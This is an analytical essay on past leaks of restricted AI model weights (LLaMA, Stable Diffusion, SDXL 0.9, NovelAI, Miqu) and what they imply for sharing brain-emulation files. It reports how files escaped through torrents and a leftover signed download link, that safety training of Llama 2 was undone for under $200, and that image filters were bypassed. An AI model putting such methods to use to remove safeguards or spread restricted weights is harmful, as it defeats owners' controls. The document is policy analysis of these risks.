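# Leaks of restricted AI model weights as a guide to how brain emulations would spread

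## Model weights, restricted access, brain emulations and base rates

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a large file of numbers called weights. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download. Others keep it on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. A few have given the file only to approved researchers, testers or customers, on the understanding that they would not share it. Several of those files soon became public. The best known contained the weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. A week after Meta released it to approved applicants only, anyone could download it from a file-sharing network, as Seger, Ovadya and colleagues noted in *Democratising AI* (2023).

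These leaks are relevant to brain emulations, computer models that reproduce a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Some neuroscientists hope to build them, but none yet exists for humans. An emulation, like a model's weights, would be stored as a file. If its makers wanted to share it with other scientists but keep it from everyone else, they might well restrict access as AI developers have, and the AI cases are the closest thing to a track record for that choice. This inference is an analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the two kinds of file are.

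### What weights are and why a copy is as good as the original

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are good, which takes a great deal of computing and money. The developer then has a file of weights and a much shorter program that reads the file and does the arithmetic.

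Anyone with the file, a compatible program and enough hardware can run the model. A copy contains the same numbers, so it gives the same results, and making one takes only disk space and download time. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner sees nothing missing.

Shevlane observed in *Structured Access* (2022) that model weights are both information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does work on the right computer. Developers have tried to release the information without fully releasing the tool. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. Users who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, and the rest got nothing. Shevlane concludes that no partial disclosure lets people do only beneficial things, because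 they know either too little to use the model or enough to use it however they like.

### Three ways to share a model

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from models whose existence the developer keeps secret to models published with all their code and training data. Leaks depend on who holds the model file, and three categories are enough to describe that. Under *fully open* release, anyone may download the file. Under *restricted release*, the owner gives a downloadable file only to approved recipients, who may be people or institutions. Under *hosted access*, people send requests to a model on the owner's computers and never receive the file.

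| | Fully open | Restricted release | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the file | Anyone | The owner and approved recipients | The owner |
| Can the owner monitor use? | No | Only through what recipients report | Yes |
| Can the owner revoke access? | No | Only by asking recipients to delete the file | Yes, at once |
| Can the owner update or retire the model? | Old copies keep working | Old copies keep working | Yes, for every user |

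Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to use the power in the right-hand column in June 2026. It suspended all access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a government order that cited national security, as Moon reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Two weeks later the company had the US government's permission to restore access to Mythos for selected organizations, according to Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). If customers had held the weights, Anthropic could have done little more than ask them to stop using the models.

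Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, give a longer list of what a host can do: limit how fast people use a model, spot odd activity, investigate abuse, and repair safeguards. The owner loses all these powers over a copy that someone has downloaded. Whoever holds the weights can also train out the safeguards that were trained into the model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a later Meta model, for under $200 of computing.

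In this respect restricted release is much closer to full openness than its name suggests. The owner keeps the choice of recipients and whatever influence a contract or a reputation gives over them. Shevlane points out that donors of information cannot take it back if they change their minds, and that recipients can easily pass it on. Solaiman adds that researchers share things within their own circles, so a file can bypass the approval process without anybody intending to publish it. Solaiman still counts approval as a guardrail because it puts some barrier in the way of sharing. That seems right, though how much of a barrier it creates is an empirical question.

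An owner can also put a technical lock on a model, either by issuing a licence key that expires or by training the model to perform well only with a secret key, which the owner can store in protected hardware. Shevlane expects licence keys to be less secure than hosting and calls controlling software on someone else's machine an uphill struggle.

Developers share model files mostly because scientists want to open a model up, alter it and measure what happens inside, which a plain question-and-answer service does not allow. Shevlane thinks hosts could offer much of this access without sharing the files, for instance by running an outside researcher's analysis on the model and sending back the results. But Shevlane concedes that many academic laboratories could not build and pay for such a service. This matters for emulations because they may well come from such laboratories.

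### Leaks and access breaches

News reports use "leak" for several different events. Here, a *leak* occurs when a restricted file appears where people its owner did not approve can download it. An *access breach* occurs when someone uses a hosted model without approval but the file itself does not get out.

An episode from April 2026 shows why the two need separate words. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and offered it to only about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's explanation that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier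 taken from another company, Mercor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access reached beyond a contractor's systems. Despite the headline, this was an access breach. The group could use Mythos while their access lasted, but nothing in the reports suggests that anyone took the weights.

One lesson from the case does apply to files. A short list of approved institutions can give access to a large number of people. David Lindner, a corporate security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that 40 companies meant thousands of people with access, and that each addition to the group made an escape more likely.

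The definition of a leak also excludes unauthorized copies that haven't turned up in public, such as one a recipient quietly gives to a friend or one a spy steals without telling anyone. Any count of leaks is therefore a lower bound on how often restricted files escape.

### Brain emulations and emulation files

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning a particular brain in detail, then building a software model that, on suitable hardware, behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish emulation from simulation using a system whose internal state *x* changes by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), where *I* is the input, and whose output depends on that state. A second system with rule *F* simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance.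 It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. Sandberg and Bostrom grant that brains are probably chaotic, so that no model will track one exactly for long, and suggest accepting errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a true emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or say that it was missing. According to the report, no one is close to emulating a human brain, and meaningful progress is confined to small animals such as worms, flies and larval fish.

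The *emulation file* is far smaller than the raw scan. The scan is a stack of microscope images. Researchers use it, along with recordings of living brains, to work out which neurons connect to which and how each one responds. The emulation file holds those results in a form that a computer can run. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues put the scan at about one exabyte (a million terabytes). A working model would need one to two terabytes of memory, about the size of a large AI model (a trillion weights at two bytes each come to two terabytes). Sending it over a one-gigabit internet connection would take two to five hours. Today's largest single chips hold 288 gigabytes, so it would fit on four to seven of them.

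A human emulation would be a much larger file. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 8,000 terabytes for a model that tracks the firing of neurons across 10<sup>15</sup> connections, and 10,000 for one with more electrical detail. A full electron-microscope map would take a billion terabytes. Sending 8,000 terabytes over the same one-gigabit line would take about two years, so for a while file size might protect a human emulation better than any contract would. Their estimate rises to a million terabytes or more if a faithful emulation must also track the brain's chemistry, and nobody yet knows which level of detail is enough.

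Apart from its size, an emulation file would closely resemble model weights. It could be copied, and Sandberg and Bostrom wrote of the economic impact of "copyable brains". Anyone with the hardware and a simulator program could run it, and it would run the same way for a thief as for the laboratory that made it. The thief would not need much knowledge of neuroscience, because on Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, emulation requires a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts change, but no understanding of why the whole is organized as it is. However, an emulation probably needs a simulated body and surroundings to supply its inputs, and a laboratory could withhold those or the simulator. Microsoft's researchers tried much the same thing with DialoGPT, but this would work only until someone else wrote a substitute.

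If an emulation can suffer, each running copy might have its own welfare, and nobody would oversee how an unauthorized copy was treated. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that emulations would be at the mercy of whoever had access to their software and hardware, but acknowledges serious doubts about whether they could be conscious at all. Sandberg, quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, advises assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly.

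Secrecy is not necessarily the safer policy. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) considered the danger to society and concluded that openness would make emulation technology safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, and possibly more dangerous if they cannot. They leaned tentatively towards openness. However, their recommendation concerned scientific methods and software, and a laboratory could publish both while still restricting access to the file of a particular brain.

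### Base rates and reference classes

A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, and the *reference class* is the set chosen as comparable. For example, someone who has lent out 40 books and lost 10 has a base rate of loss of one in four. To estimate whether a colleague will return a book, they could instead count only the 15 books they lent to colleagues, of which they lost one. This narrower class looks more like the case at hand, but its much lower loss rate is based on far fewer books. No formula determines which class to use, so the choice requires an argument about which differences between borrowers matter.

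The leak rate for restricted models is harder to estimate than the loss rate for lent books. A lender remembers the books that came back, but a model that stayed with its approved recipients makes no news, so a list compiled from headlines would put the leak rate at 100 per cent. A file that has stayed private for a month is also much weaker evidence that restricted files stay private than one that has done so for five years, because it has had less time to leak.

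If emulation files went only to vetted researchers, how likely is a public copy, and how soon? The relevant cases are those in which an owner gave a working file to approved people and hoped it would stay with them. Hosted models like Mythos don't count, because their users never had a file to pass on.

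## How LLaMA went from request-only to public in a week

LLaMA is the best-documented case of this kind because one of the people who spread the file kept notes through the night and posted them. Less is documented about how Meta chose its recipients, though this matters more for judging whether other restricted files would leak, since a leak from a loosely run approval process is weak evidence about a strict one.

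### Who could get the weights

On Friday 24 February, Meta (2023) announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta explained that few researchers could study large language models in full, because training and running them took so much computing, and that smaller models trained on more text would let more people take part. LLaMA's small size made it useful to poorly funded laboratories, and practical for hobbyists once it leaked.

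Meta promised to decide case by case on applications for access from academic researchers, people affiliated with government, civil society or academic organizations, and industry research laboratories anywhere in the world. The licence covered only noncommercial research, and recipients could not transfer it to anyone else. Meta said these restrictions were meant to maintain integrity and prevent misuse. Still, an enormous number of people were eligible to apply. Meta's own post described the company as "publicly releasing" LLaMA, and anyone could download the program for running the model. Meta restricted only the weights, and some readers thought that all of LLaMA was open source.

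Applicants filled in a Google form. According to Meta's instructions in a surviving copy of the project page, *LLaMA*, approved applicants received an email with a signed link, a web address containing a code that authorizes a download. A short script from Meta used the link to download the files from the company's servers. The link worked for anyone who had it until Meta switched it off.

It is unclear how closely Meta read the applications. The form had a compulsory field for previous publications, and one applicant said in an online discussion of the leak that they had entered "None" and still got the weights very quickly. This is only one person's account, and Meta may have checked something else, such as the applicant's employer. But it suggests a lighter check than the one Meta had described for an earlier language model, OPT-175B, when it gave priority to published researchers with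 institutional email addresses and screened every request by hand. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, later wrote to Meta that the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal", as Hawley's office put it in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). But they also asked Meta in the letter what its criteria were, so their view isn't independent evidence.

In June, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, so the number was not public then. The only large figure in circulation is from July, when Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use*. That figure counts requests, not approvals, and covers nearly five months, almost all of them after the leak.

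Nobody can work out how likely a typical recipient was to leak LLaMA without knowing how many recipients there were. If Meta had approved 5,000 people by early March, a typical recipient was 25 times less likely to leak the file than if it had approved 200. The file got out just as quickly in either case, because one leak was enough to make it public.

### The post on 4chan

According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, a user called "llamanon" posted the weights on the technology board of 4chan, an anonymous message board, in a thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. The post pointed to a torrent, which lets people download files from one another instead of from a central server. Each downloader passes pieces on to others, so the owner of the files can't stop the sharing by getting a single computer switched off.

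The magazine timed the post at about 9:45 pm in India on Thursday, which would be 2 March, six days after the announcement. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both dated it to Friday 3 March. Time zones do not explain the difference, because Thursday evening in India is Thursday morning in the United States. The post therefore came six or seven days after the announcement. Whoever obtained the files from Meta had held them for less time than that, because Meta first had to receive and approve an application.

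Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's own project page on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can publicly suggest changes. In the proposal's title, they recommended the torrent as a way to "save bandwidth". They also included the link to Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the approval process. People who visited the page to apply for the weights could now find a copy without applying.

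### Meta's own link and the mirror that replaced it

The most detailed account of the following weekend comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who helped spread the model. Presser published the transcript of an interview with The Verge under the username shawwn (2023) and kept a running log on a page called *llama-dl*.

Presser started downloading the torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours. Not wanting to wait, Presser looked through the files that had already arrived and discovered a working download link to Meta's servers. The leaker had left their personal link in the torrent, apparently by accident. It delivered up to 220 megabytes a second, and Presser was experimenting with LLaMA within about 30 minutes. In the log, Presser recorded a little over 19 minutes for all four models, which came to 235 gigabytes. (The torrent's speed varied. At the 11 megabytes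 a second that Presser measured on 4 March, it would have taken about six hours, as a later version of *llama-dl* acknowledges.)

Presser announced the discovery on Twitter, and within two hours Meta had closed the link. By then it was about 2 am. Presser, who was at a party, began copying the files to R2, a storage service run by Cloudflare. Most storage companies charge for each gigabyte downloaded, so sharing a popular model can cost thousands of dollars, but R2 didn't charge for downloads. About 90 minutes later Presser had a complete mirror, another public copy of the files.

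| When (US Central time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announced LLaMA and invited applications |
| 2 March, about 10:15 am, or some time on 3 March | "llamanon" posted the torrent on 4chan |
| Around midnight, 4–5 March | Presser publicized the leaker's link to Meta's servers |
| 5 March, by 2:43 am | Meta closed the link |
| 5 March, by 3:58 am | Presser finished the mirror |
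| 5 March, by 9:51 am | A user reported running the largest model on one rented chip |

These times imply that Meta left the leaker's link open for at least a day after the 4chan post, and perhaps for more than two and a half days. During that time, anyone who looked inside the torrent could download the restricted files from Meta itself. Meta was able to act quickly, since it closed the link within two hours after Presser drew attention to it in the middle of a Saturday night. Perhaps nobody there had examined the torrent before then, or perhaps nobody thought the link was worth closing when the files were already public.

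Closing it achieved little, because the torrent still worked and the mirror soon let people download the full set in under two hours. Presser guessed that thousands of people used the mirror, based on more than 140,000 views of the announcement. Presser acknowledged that determined people could have used the torrent, so LLaMA would have been public without the mirror, though fewer people might have bothered to download it that weekend.

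The size of the files did little to protect Meta either. A mouse emulation of one to two terabytes would be four to nine times as large and would take 7 to 14 hours to download at the mirror's speed of 40 megabytes a second.

Presser defended helping by saying that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. People had also called GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, too dangerous to release, and four years later it had caused no widespread harm. Presser accepted that sharing models might become dangerous within ten years but thought that point was still some way off. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, quoted in The Verge, disagreed and expected the leak to bring a flood of personalized spam and phishing.

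Presser also expected no punishment. Using a private link meant for someone else might technically be illegal, Presser wrote, but Meta would damage its reputation among researchers if it pursued people for using something it advertised as open source. LLaMA therefore spread partly because people believed that the file was fairly harmless and that its owner would not sue. People would not necessarily believe either of these things about a file they thought might be capable of suffering.

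### Whether Meta could identify the leaker

The forgotten link should have made the leaker easy to trace. Presser supposed that Meta had generated a separate link for each approved applicant. If so, Meta could identify the leaker by looking up the link in the torrent. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had included a unique code meant for tracing leakers, which was probably the same link. It also said that Meta seemed to have taken no action in the first few days.

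No published account appears to name the leaker. Meta may have identified them privately, or decided that a public dispute with a researcher would do it more harm than good. Presser thought the leaker was an approved outsider, not a Meta employee, which fits the kind of link involved. But the link identifies only the applicant Meta sent it to, who may have posted the files or shared them with a colleague who did.

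A more careful leaker could have removed the link in seconds, which might have left Meta with no trail. An owner can hide a different mark in each recipient's copy, for example by making tiny changes to some of the weights, and use it to trace a leaked file to its source. Meta apparently did not do this. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official version and told The Verge that they matched. If the match was exact, every recipient had the same file, so its contents could not have identified the leaker.

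### What people could do with the files

LLaMA was a raw text predictor, not a ready-made chatbot. Di Ferrante thought that anyone used to setting up servers for complex projects could get it running, given time and proper instructions. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the main constraint, because most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version.

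That constraint loosened within days. The smallest model initially took close to 30 gigabytes of memory on a graphics chip, according to Analytics India Magazine, but users soon fitted it onto an RTX 3060, an ordinary gaming card, by quantizing it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Someone else ran it on a standard desktop processor at several words a second. On the morning of 5 March, Presser passed on a report from someone running the largest model on a single high-end chip, rented for $1.50 an hour. That model's 65 billion weights take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each but 65 gigabytes at one byte each, so the quantized version fitted into the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory.

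Lack of know-how was a slightly more persistent problem. A language model gives a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program running it has to pick one. In Presser's judgement, Meta's program allowed too much randomness when picking. It also had no penalty for repetition, so the model tended to repeat itself. Many people on Twitter decided that LLaMA itself was bad. Presser had doubts too, complaining in the log that one of the larger models seemed unable to identify Captain Picard of *Star Trek*.

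After changing the settings, Presser thought the model came very close to GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model available only through hosted access. This was one enthusiast's opinion, based largely on asking the model about *Star Trek*, but it suggests that part of the problem had been the program and not the weights. Presser had pointed other users to the improved settings by 7 March, so lack of expertise delayed outsiders by less than a week. A laboratory that lost an emulation file but kept its simulator secret would probably gain more time, because Meta had already published a working program that outsiders only had to adjust.

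### Meta's reply

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak, and it refused to discuss the origin of the files with The Verge. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a spokesperson who acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but said "the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Meta also said it would continue its open research, as Fortune (2023) reported, while asking websites to remove copies of the model on copyright grounds.

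The statement is puzzling if Meta was relying on the approval process, since by then anyone could get the weights without it. Some online commenters concluded that Meta had designed the release to leak. The company did have something to gain from openness. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival developer Anthropic, wrote in a newsletter quoted by CyberScoop that Meta was using open access to distinguish itself from its competitors. But a company that wanted LLaMA to be public had no need to close the link or send copyright notices.

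Meta probably preferred to keep LLaMA among researchers but would not go to much trouble to do so. It could have approved fewer people in the first week, marked each copy individually, or closed the link as soon as the torrent appeared. None of this would have stopped a determined leaker, though marked copies might have deterred one. An owner with more to lose would probably take such steps, so LLaMA's six or seven days likely underestimates how long a carefully guarded file would stay private.

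Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to strike a balance and ended up "in the worst place of all", because the model was still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Meserole was right about the formal rules, since people still had to apply for access. But many did not wait, and The Verge easily found AI researchers who had downloaded the leaked copy. Biderman was more concerned about later releases, and argued that researchers would find it harder to release anything if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology.

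### Whether the leak was predictable

In February 2023, the same month that Meta began sharing LLaMA on request, Solaiman wrote that restricting access to a downloadable system is "unreliable as a technical mechanism" because the owner cannot fully monitor whether users share their screens, their login details or the weights themselves. Solaiman cited the 2022 leak of the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. However, Meta had previously shared OPT-175B on request without any known public leak. Solaiman's argument gave Meta good reason to expect that LLaMA might leak, but no way to predict how soon.

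Blumenthal and Hawley were less forgiving in their letter of 6 June to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They wrote that the full model had appeared online "regrettably, but predictably" within days, and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely given the "seemingly minimal protections". They put "leak" in quotation marks and pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

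The senators also asked when Meta thought full access was necessary despite the risk, and whether it had considered hosted access, or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's own computers. This is close to what Shevlane had recommended the year before. Shevlane's worry that academic laboratories could not afford to provide such a service hardly applied to Meta.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science, VentureBeat reported. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told the same outlet that releasing LLaMA had not been an unacceptable risk. He argued that it was less capable than the largest hosted models and not dramatically bigger than models that were already open. An institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model, called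 Falcon, so keeping LLaMA private would have made little difference to the spread of language models. If Manning was right, Meta had little to gain from guarding the weights closely. In July it made the next version, Llama 2, freely available for commercial use.

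## Leaks of Stable Diffusion, NovelAI, SDXL and Miqu

LLaMA is one of at least five models whose restricted weights became public between August 2022 and January 2024. The other four are three image generators (Stable Diffusion, SDXL 0.9 and one from the company NovelAI) and a language model known as Miqu. Not all of these cases were failures of restricted release, because NovelAI had never given its weights to anyone, and the developers of Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 had already said that they would soon publish theirs.

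In a *recipient leak*, someone who has the file with the owner's approval makes it public or passes it to someone who does. In a *theft*, someone takes the file from a computer they had no permission to use. Only recipient leaks are evidence of how well approved people keep a file to themselves. Either a recipient or a thief can cause an *early leak*, which happens after the owner has announced that it will publish the file, so the owner loses only a few days or weeks of control. LLaMA was probably a recipient leak. It was not an early leak, because Meta had announced no plan to release the weights to everybody.

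### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich led the work, and the start-up Stability AI provided the computers. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* described a first release, for researchers only, and promised a public release "soon". Anyone could already download the code, but researchers had to request access to the weights before downloading them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

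That first stage began between 8 and 12 August 2022. A page that the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases had online on 12 August mentioned the sign-up for researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), published on 18 August, dated the researcher release to the previous week. Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), published a week after the public release, dated that release to 22 August. The new licence is also dated 22 August. The restricted stage therefore lasted 10 to 14 days.

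Before Stable Diffusion's public release, its developers offered the weights only for academic research, on request, and recipients agreed not to distribute them "directly or indirectly" without consent. The developers called this "an experiment in safe and community-driven publication". *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) replaced these terms when the model went public, and the record of the change preserves the old wording.

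Someone reportedly broke those terms. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* describes a leak on 4chan before the release date, after which users there made fake pornographic pictures of celebrities. The database dates the incident to 17 August, but its only source is a TechCrunch article, and it does not specify whether the leak happened that day or people were already using the leaked file by then. ActuIA, a French news site about AI, also mentions a leak before the release, but it may have taken this from the same article.

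If the file leaked on 17 August, it had stayed restricted for five to nine days. Otherwise, it could have leaked at any point in the restricted stage, so we can only say that it stayed restricted for at most two weeks. Even that limit assumes TechCrunch was right that the leak came before the release.

The leaker's identity is also unclear. A recipient is the obvious suspect, because there were many of them and passing on the file took no skill. ETCentric gave the number of researchers as just over a thousand. It wrote that they had received the code, but since the code was open to everyone, it presumably meant the weights. This is a rare piece of information, as neither Meta nor Mistral, the company behind Miqu, published a comparable figure. It suggests that more than 99.9 per cent of recipients could have behaved perfectly and the file would still have got out. (The announcement also mentions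 over 10,000 beta testers, who were making 1.7 million images a day. They seem to have used a hosted version, so they had no file to leak.)

Stability AI and its partners went ahead with the public release. The new licence let anyone copy, alter and share the weights, even commercially, as long as they passed on a list of forbidden uses. On 18 August ETCentric still expected the release "in the coming weeks", but it came four days later. The leak may have removed the reason to wait, or the company may have been vague about its timetable.

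People who used the leaked copy had the weights before the safeguards were ready. In the same update that opened the weights, Esser added a filter for explicit images and an invisible watermark that marks each picture as machine-made to the program for running them. Getting the weights early made little difference in the long run, because users of the public version easily got around its filters, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out. But an owner that plans to share a file before finishing its safeguards is relying on nobody leaking it in the meantime.

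### SDXL 0.9

Ten months later Stability AI tried much the same thing with a larger image generator, SDXL 0.9. The company announced on 22 June 2023 that researchers could apply for the weights, while everyone else could use the model through hosted services. It wanted to collect feedback before publishing the finished version, SDXL 1.0, in mid-July. Stability AI required applicants to log in to Hugging Face with an academic email address. This would have kept out some casual applicants, but many students and university staff have one.

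Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* was much stricter than the few lines that had covered Stable Diffusion. It gave each recipient a personal licence that the company could withdraw at any time. Recipients could not publish, host or otherwise make the weights available without written consent. A recipient who broke the terms lost the licence automatically and had to cover Stability AI's losses and legal costs if claims arose from their use of the model.

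The file leaked anyway. Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models, started a guide to SDXL on 7 July, with a dated list of changes. The guide told readers that the model had leaked to torrent sites. Civitai crossed out that passage when it found, by 9 July, that Stability AI had opened the downloads to everyone. So the leak came at most 17 days after the announcement, and probably at most 15. It may well have come sooner, since the guide gives no date for the first torrent.

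The leaker could have been a researcher who had applied for access in the normal way, or one of the testers and "community creators" who, according to Civitai, also had early access. Civitai had uploaded a copy to its own site and promised to keep it closed until Stability AI authorized opening access. It isn't clear whether that copy came from Stability AI or from a torrent.

Stability AI's response was confusing. Civitai found no official announcement when the downloads opened. On 11 July the application form was back, but the company was accepting every application. This may have been a deliberate retreat, or someone may have changed a setting by mistake and then tried to limit the damage. The form could still record who had accepted the licence, but that is a much weaker control than screening applicants. SDXL 1.0 came out on 26 July.

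It is unclear whether the stricter contract prevented any leaks. The penalties could deter only a leaker who expected Stability AI to identify them. The one automatic penalty, losing permission to use SDXL 0.9, was a weak deterrent because a better version would be free within weeks. A contract might deter people more if the owner could trace copies and the recipients had something larger to lose, such as their research funding.

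Malware was a small obstacle for people looking for the leaked file. Civitai warned that malicious files were circulating under SDXL's name, and advised readers never to open a suspicious file in the older .ckpt format, which can contain hidden programs as well as weights. The problem did not last long, because the official SDXL download soon opened. Anyone using a leaked emulation file would run a similar risk, at least until a trusted person had checked a copy.

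### NovelAI

NovelAI, a subscription service owned by a company called Anlatan, launched an image generator on 3 October 2022. Customers typed descriptions and received pictures, but never had access to the weights. On 6 October, intruders broke into the company's systems and took its files. Anlatan had no approved recipients who could have broken a promise not to share the weights.

The intruders took weights as well as code. A user later posted a copy of two complaints from Anlatan to Google in a Hugging Face discussion titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*. According to the complaints, dated 12 November, people were using online notebooks to distribute leaked "checkpoint" files, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Other users in the discussion dismissed the poster as a spammer, but the copied complaints fit a notice that Anlatan sent to GitHub on 30 November. In it, Anlatan (2022)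 accused another user of distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The notice covered the user's project and 23 copies of it.

NovelAI's weights leaked three days after customers started using the service, the shortest interval of any of the leaks. That interval doesn't show how long approved people keep a secret, because it isn't counted from when anyone outside received the file. It measures only how soon somebody broke into one particular company. The weights must have existed before the launch, and intruders could have stolen them then if they had got in earlier.

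The theft is still relevant to restricted release, because each recipient's computers are another place to steal the file from. An owner that shares a file with 20 laboratories depends on the security of all 20 as well as the honesty of their staff. If a thief takes the file from one of them and posts it anonymously, outsiders may not be able to tell the theft from a leak by a recipient. Some of the other leaks could have happened this way, though nothing in the record suggests it.

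A thief who breaks into the owner's computers may get more than a recipient could leak. Anlatan complained that the project on GitHub contained part of the software behind its service, which it called "hydra". An emulation laboratory that withheld its simulator from recipients would gain some protection against dishonest recipients, but none against somebody who broke in and copied everything.

### Miqu

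Miqu is the most informative of the four cases for anyone who wants to share a file with a few trusted institutions without publishing it. VentureBeat reported that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face around 28 January 2024. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan that day. The model did very well on standard tests, and its instructions specified the prompt format used by Mistral, a French AI company. Some people guessed that the name was short for "Mistral quantized".

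Some people also suspected that Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, since it sometimes released new models by posting just a torrent link. On 31 January, the day Slashdot carried the news, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. His account has no independent confirmation, but he had little reason to invent it, because a leak by a customer's employee is awkward for a company that wants to sell models to other businesses.

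An employee of a company that Mistral had approved leaked the file. The employee may never have signed anything with Mistral, or even known what the company had agreed to. David Lindner made a similar point about the companies approved to use Mythos. An owner that vets institutions still has to find out how many people at each one can copy the file.

Nobody outside Mistral and the customer knows when the customer received the model. Mensch said that Mistral had built it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and that the main stage of training finished on the day Mistral released another model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023. The customer therefore had the finished model for at most about 123 days before the leak, and could in principle have received it on the day of the leak.

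The true figure is probably well above zero. Mistral had made the model in a hurry for its first customers, and by January Mensch was calling it old, so the customer had probably been using it for weeks or months. This is an inference from a short social media post, though, so it would be wrong to enter a midpoint of two months as a measurement.

The number of recipients is uncertain too. Mensch wrote of "a few selected customers", but also said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". He may have used the second phrase to play down the leak. If it was accurate, Miqu is weaker evidence about tightly held files.

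The leaked copy of Miqu had been quantized, which removes some of the precision in each weight. Someone soon converted it back to a standard format, but that could not restore the lost precision. The loss hardly mattered to users. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* described user tests in which Miqu mostly matched or beat Mixtral, the best model that Mistral had published. On one test, only GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did better. Sending recipients a slightly degraded copy is therefore poor protection, at least if the copy must still be useful to them.

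Mensch did not explain the watermark. A different mark in each customer's copy would account for how specific he could be within three days. But the mark may have shown only that the model was Mistral's, and the company may have found the culprit by asking around. Either way, the watermark did not prevent the leak. The employee may not have known about it, and a hidden mark can deter only people who suspect it is there.

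Mistral didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the file. Mensch commented on the page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the same page, a user said that Mistral did not seem to care and advised contacting the company before taking anything down. Mensch had promised better models soon, so the company probably thought it had lost little. An owner that considered the file dangerous, or thought that copies of it might suffer, would not have been so relaxed and might have chosen its customers more carefully.

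### Disputed cases and incidents that were not weight leaks

In the autumn of 2022 Stability AI briefly described another release as a leak. Runway had posted version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, and Stability AI asked the site to take it down. In *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c wrote for Hugging Face that Stability AI considered the model its intellectual property, and invited both companies to explain themselves in public. Runway's chief executive replied that Runway had helped to create Stable Diffusion, denied any breach, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

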